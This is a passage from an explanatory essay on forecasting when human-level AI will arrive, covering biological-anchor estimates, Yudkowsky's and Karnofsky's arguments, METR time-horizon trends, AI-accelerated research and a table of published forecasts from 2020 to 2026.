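Perhaps human-level ability has arrived, but unevenly. In late November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same issue he called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was highly intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. The proof needs better confirmation than a newsletter, and his other remarks are one user's impressions. But the pattern fits GPT-5's very uneven scores across the abilities on that scale. Unevenness alone doesn't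 explain why the weak areas stay weak when developers have so much computing power.

Machine learning may simply use computing power less well than brains do. If Cotra's factor of 1,000 is right, human-level AI needs about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 had half of that. The usual recipe for training language models implies a much larger gap. Training takes about six operations for each parameter at each token. For a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and 20 tokens for each parameter, the total is

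6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP

or about 2,000 times what Grok 4 used. If inefficiency is the whole problem, more computing power and better algorithms should steadily reduce it.

The estimate for the brain may also be too low, since each neuron may do more than pass on simple signals. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP a second. At that rate, a lifetime would also come to 10³⁰ FLOP. Language models now prove new theorems after training with far less compute than that, so at least some kinds of abstract reasoning do not seem to require it.

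The remaining possibility is that the models lack an ingredient. In discussing the lifetime anchor, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's deep networks, and that nobody yet knows how it works. Cotra discounted the anchor because rich companies had not already succeeded. If Byrnes's assumption holds, she was wrong to discount it for that reason, since no company can pay to run an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

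Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true factor to be below one. For example, if a brain uses 30 neurons in a loop to produce a steady rhythm, a programmer who understands what the loop does can replace it with one line of code for a sine wave, which takes far less computing than simulating the neurons.

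On these assumptions, training a human-level system from scratch could cost less than $10 million. Byrnes thought it plausible (a chance of more than about 25 per cent) that mature systems would follow within ten years of understanding the algorithm. A missing ingredient would therefore make the date hard to predict, but not necessarily distant. Companies already own far more hardware than such a system would need, so progress after the discovery could be very fast.

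Inefficiency is hard to tell from a missing ingredient, because a better algorithm would fix either. One clue is what happens as models grow. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that learning an unfamiliar game did not depend on anything very hard to find. Nobody has reported a comparable jump in models' ability to form lasting memories, so a missing ingredient is more plausible there.

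### Can the brain date anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that no figure from biology can date human-level AI. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky compared using such a figure to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and expecting AGI once a computer can draw 20 watts. That mistake is obvious because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

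An earlier forecast gives Yudkowsky some support. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also predicted that Cotra's date would be too late. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation, so a forecast that assumes they will stick to current methods should give too late a date.

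Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. If developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force by a certain year, it will probably arrive by then, because they would use any cheaper method they found earlier. This is a good answer to the objection that future AI may work differently. But the limit holds only if brute force would eventually succeed, and someone who thinks an ingredient is missing has no reason to accept that.

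In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 network had halved every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving, every two to three years. Instead, algorithms for leading models became about three times as efficient each year. Together with the growth in hardware, this made effective computing power grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 she had expected. Over five years, that compounds to a more than 200-fold difference.

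We can put the faster rates into Cotra's framework. After five years in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was worth about 240 times as much as the same computing in 2020:

(5 × 10²⁶) × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is already 12 times her median for the lifetime anchor. If effective computing power kept growing 10.7 times a year, the largest training run would reach her short-horizon median in 2028, her medium-horizon median in late 2030 and her long-horizon median in early 2033. These medians differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates span only about five years because growth is so fast. Reaching the long-horizon median on that schedule would take about 19,000 times as much actual computing as Grok 4 used, which companies may not be able to afford. Alexander reports a more careful calculation by John Crox, who used similar data in an updated version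 of Cotra's model and got 2030.

Alexander also notes that the entirely new paradigm Yudkowsky thought likely has not appeared so far. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning would work sooner than Cotra expected or because someone would replace it. The evidence since 2020 suggests an earlier date, as Yudkowsky predicted, mainly because deep learning has improved quickly.

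### The length of tasks

Most forecasters who expect human-level AI soon now start from trends in what AI systems can do rather than from the brain. They look especially at the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

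In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", or two working days. This shows that the model can often complete long pieces of work. METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the trend to forecast an Automated Coder. This is AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, while his colleague Eli Lifland estimated four and a half. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, so

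7 × 4 months = 28 months

At the group's earlier estimate of a five-and-a-half-month doubling time, it would take 38 months. The choice of target matters less. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which shortens the wait by only about six months if horizons double every four months. This calculation is simpler than the group's model. It also mixes two standards, because Kokotajlo's requirement is for tasks the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, and a model can manage only shorter tasks that reliably.

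The trend has deeper problems than the arithmetic. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they don't know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster, and the predicted date can depend heavily on the answer.

They therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers. They define u as how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it, estimate how long u − 1 takes to double, and extend the trend until u reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, if AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and u − 1 doubles every six months, AI would make them twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. Engineers' speed is closer to what matters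 to a company, but it is hard to measure, and the forecaster still has to decide what speed is enough.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's tasks misrepresent actual work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are neater than most of what people do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, and the data show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the published trends predict. This is probably the best evidence against the fast forecasts, but it covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has published less detail.

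### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research on AI, progress could become faster than any past trend suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR then made its own estimate in the autumn: Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI.

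These two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, measured on a scale where equal multiples count equally, its own contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is less than two. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so AI's contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to 2.4. If human-level AI were ten years away at the old pace, a constant speed-up of 1.7 would bring it to about six. It would come sooner still if each improvement in AI made research faster again.

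Naam's data and METR's estimate support different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Naam looks at how long a task an AI can complete, while METR estimated how fast a whole company is advancing. A model that often fails at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they give it short ones and check the results. The data also come from different companies, so nobody can yet say whether OpenAI and Google have accelerated similarly.

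### The published forecasts

METR's estimate changed several people's minds. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

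Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were only then accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. He is right to be wary of such large changes, because a small error in the rate of acceleration can move a date by years.

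The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave much later dates in its June 2026 report. Its test for AGI is demanding, since a system must be better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by one half gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, although combining medians this way is rough.

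| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2050 | Brain comparison and computing trends |
| Cannell, 2022 | AGI | About 75% by 2032 | Brain comparison and computing trends |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Trends in AI performance |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Expert judgement |
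| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Trends and METR's estimate |
| *Quickly, There’s No Time* | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement of the same evidence |

The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An Automated Coder could exist while AI was still poor at law or management, and neither it nor a Superhuman AI Researcher would necessarily be human-level AI. But definitions can't explain all of a gap of more than 20 years. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027, but AI that can do every desk job only in 2050, has to explain why the automated researchers would take so long to develop AI that can do the other jobs. They might lack data from other professions, or need experiments that take years.

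Only Cotra's and Cannell's forecasts rest directly on the comparison with the brain. The AI Futures forecasts depend on software tasks, engineers' speed and companies' revenue, so they would not be undermined if the claims about cortex and human evolution were false. For the same reason, an Automated Coder in 2028 would not show that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and culture. But anyone who extends these trends from software to nearly all cognitive work must still assume either that no other hard ingredient is missing or that automated researchers will find whatever is missing.
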